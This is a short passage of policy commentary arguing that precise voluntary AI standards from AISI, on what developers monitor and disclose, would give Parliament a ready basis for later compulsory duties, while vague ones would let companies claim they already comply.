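The draft standards are voluntary, but they could become the basis for law. If AISI specifies exactly what a developer should monitor and disclose, Parliament can later make those duties compulsory without working them out from scratch. Vague standards would be much less help to a future minister, and companies could claim to meet them already.
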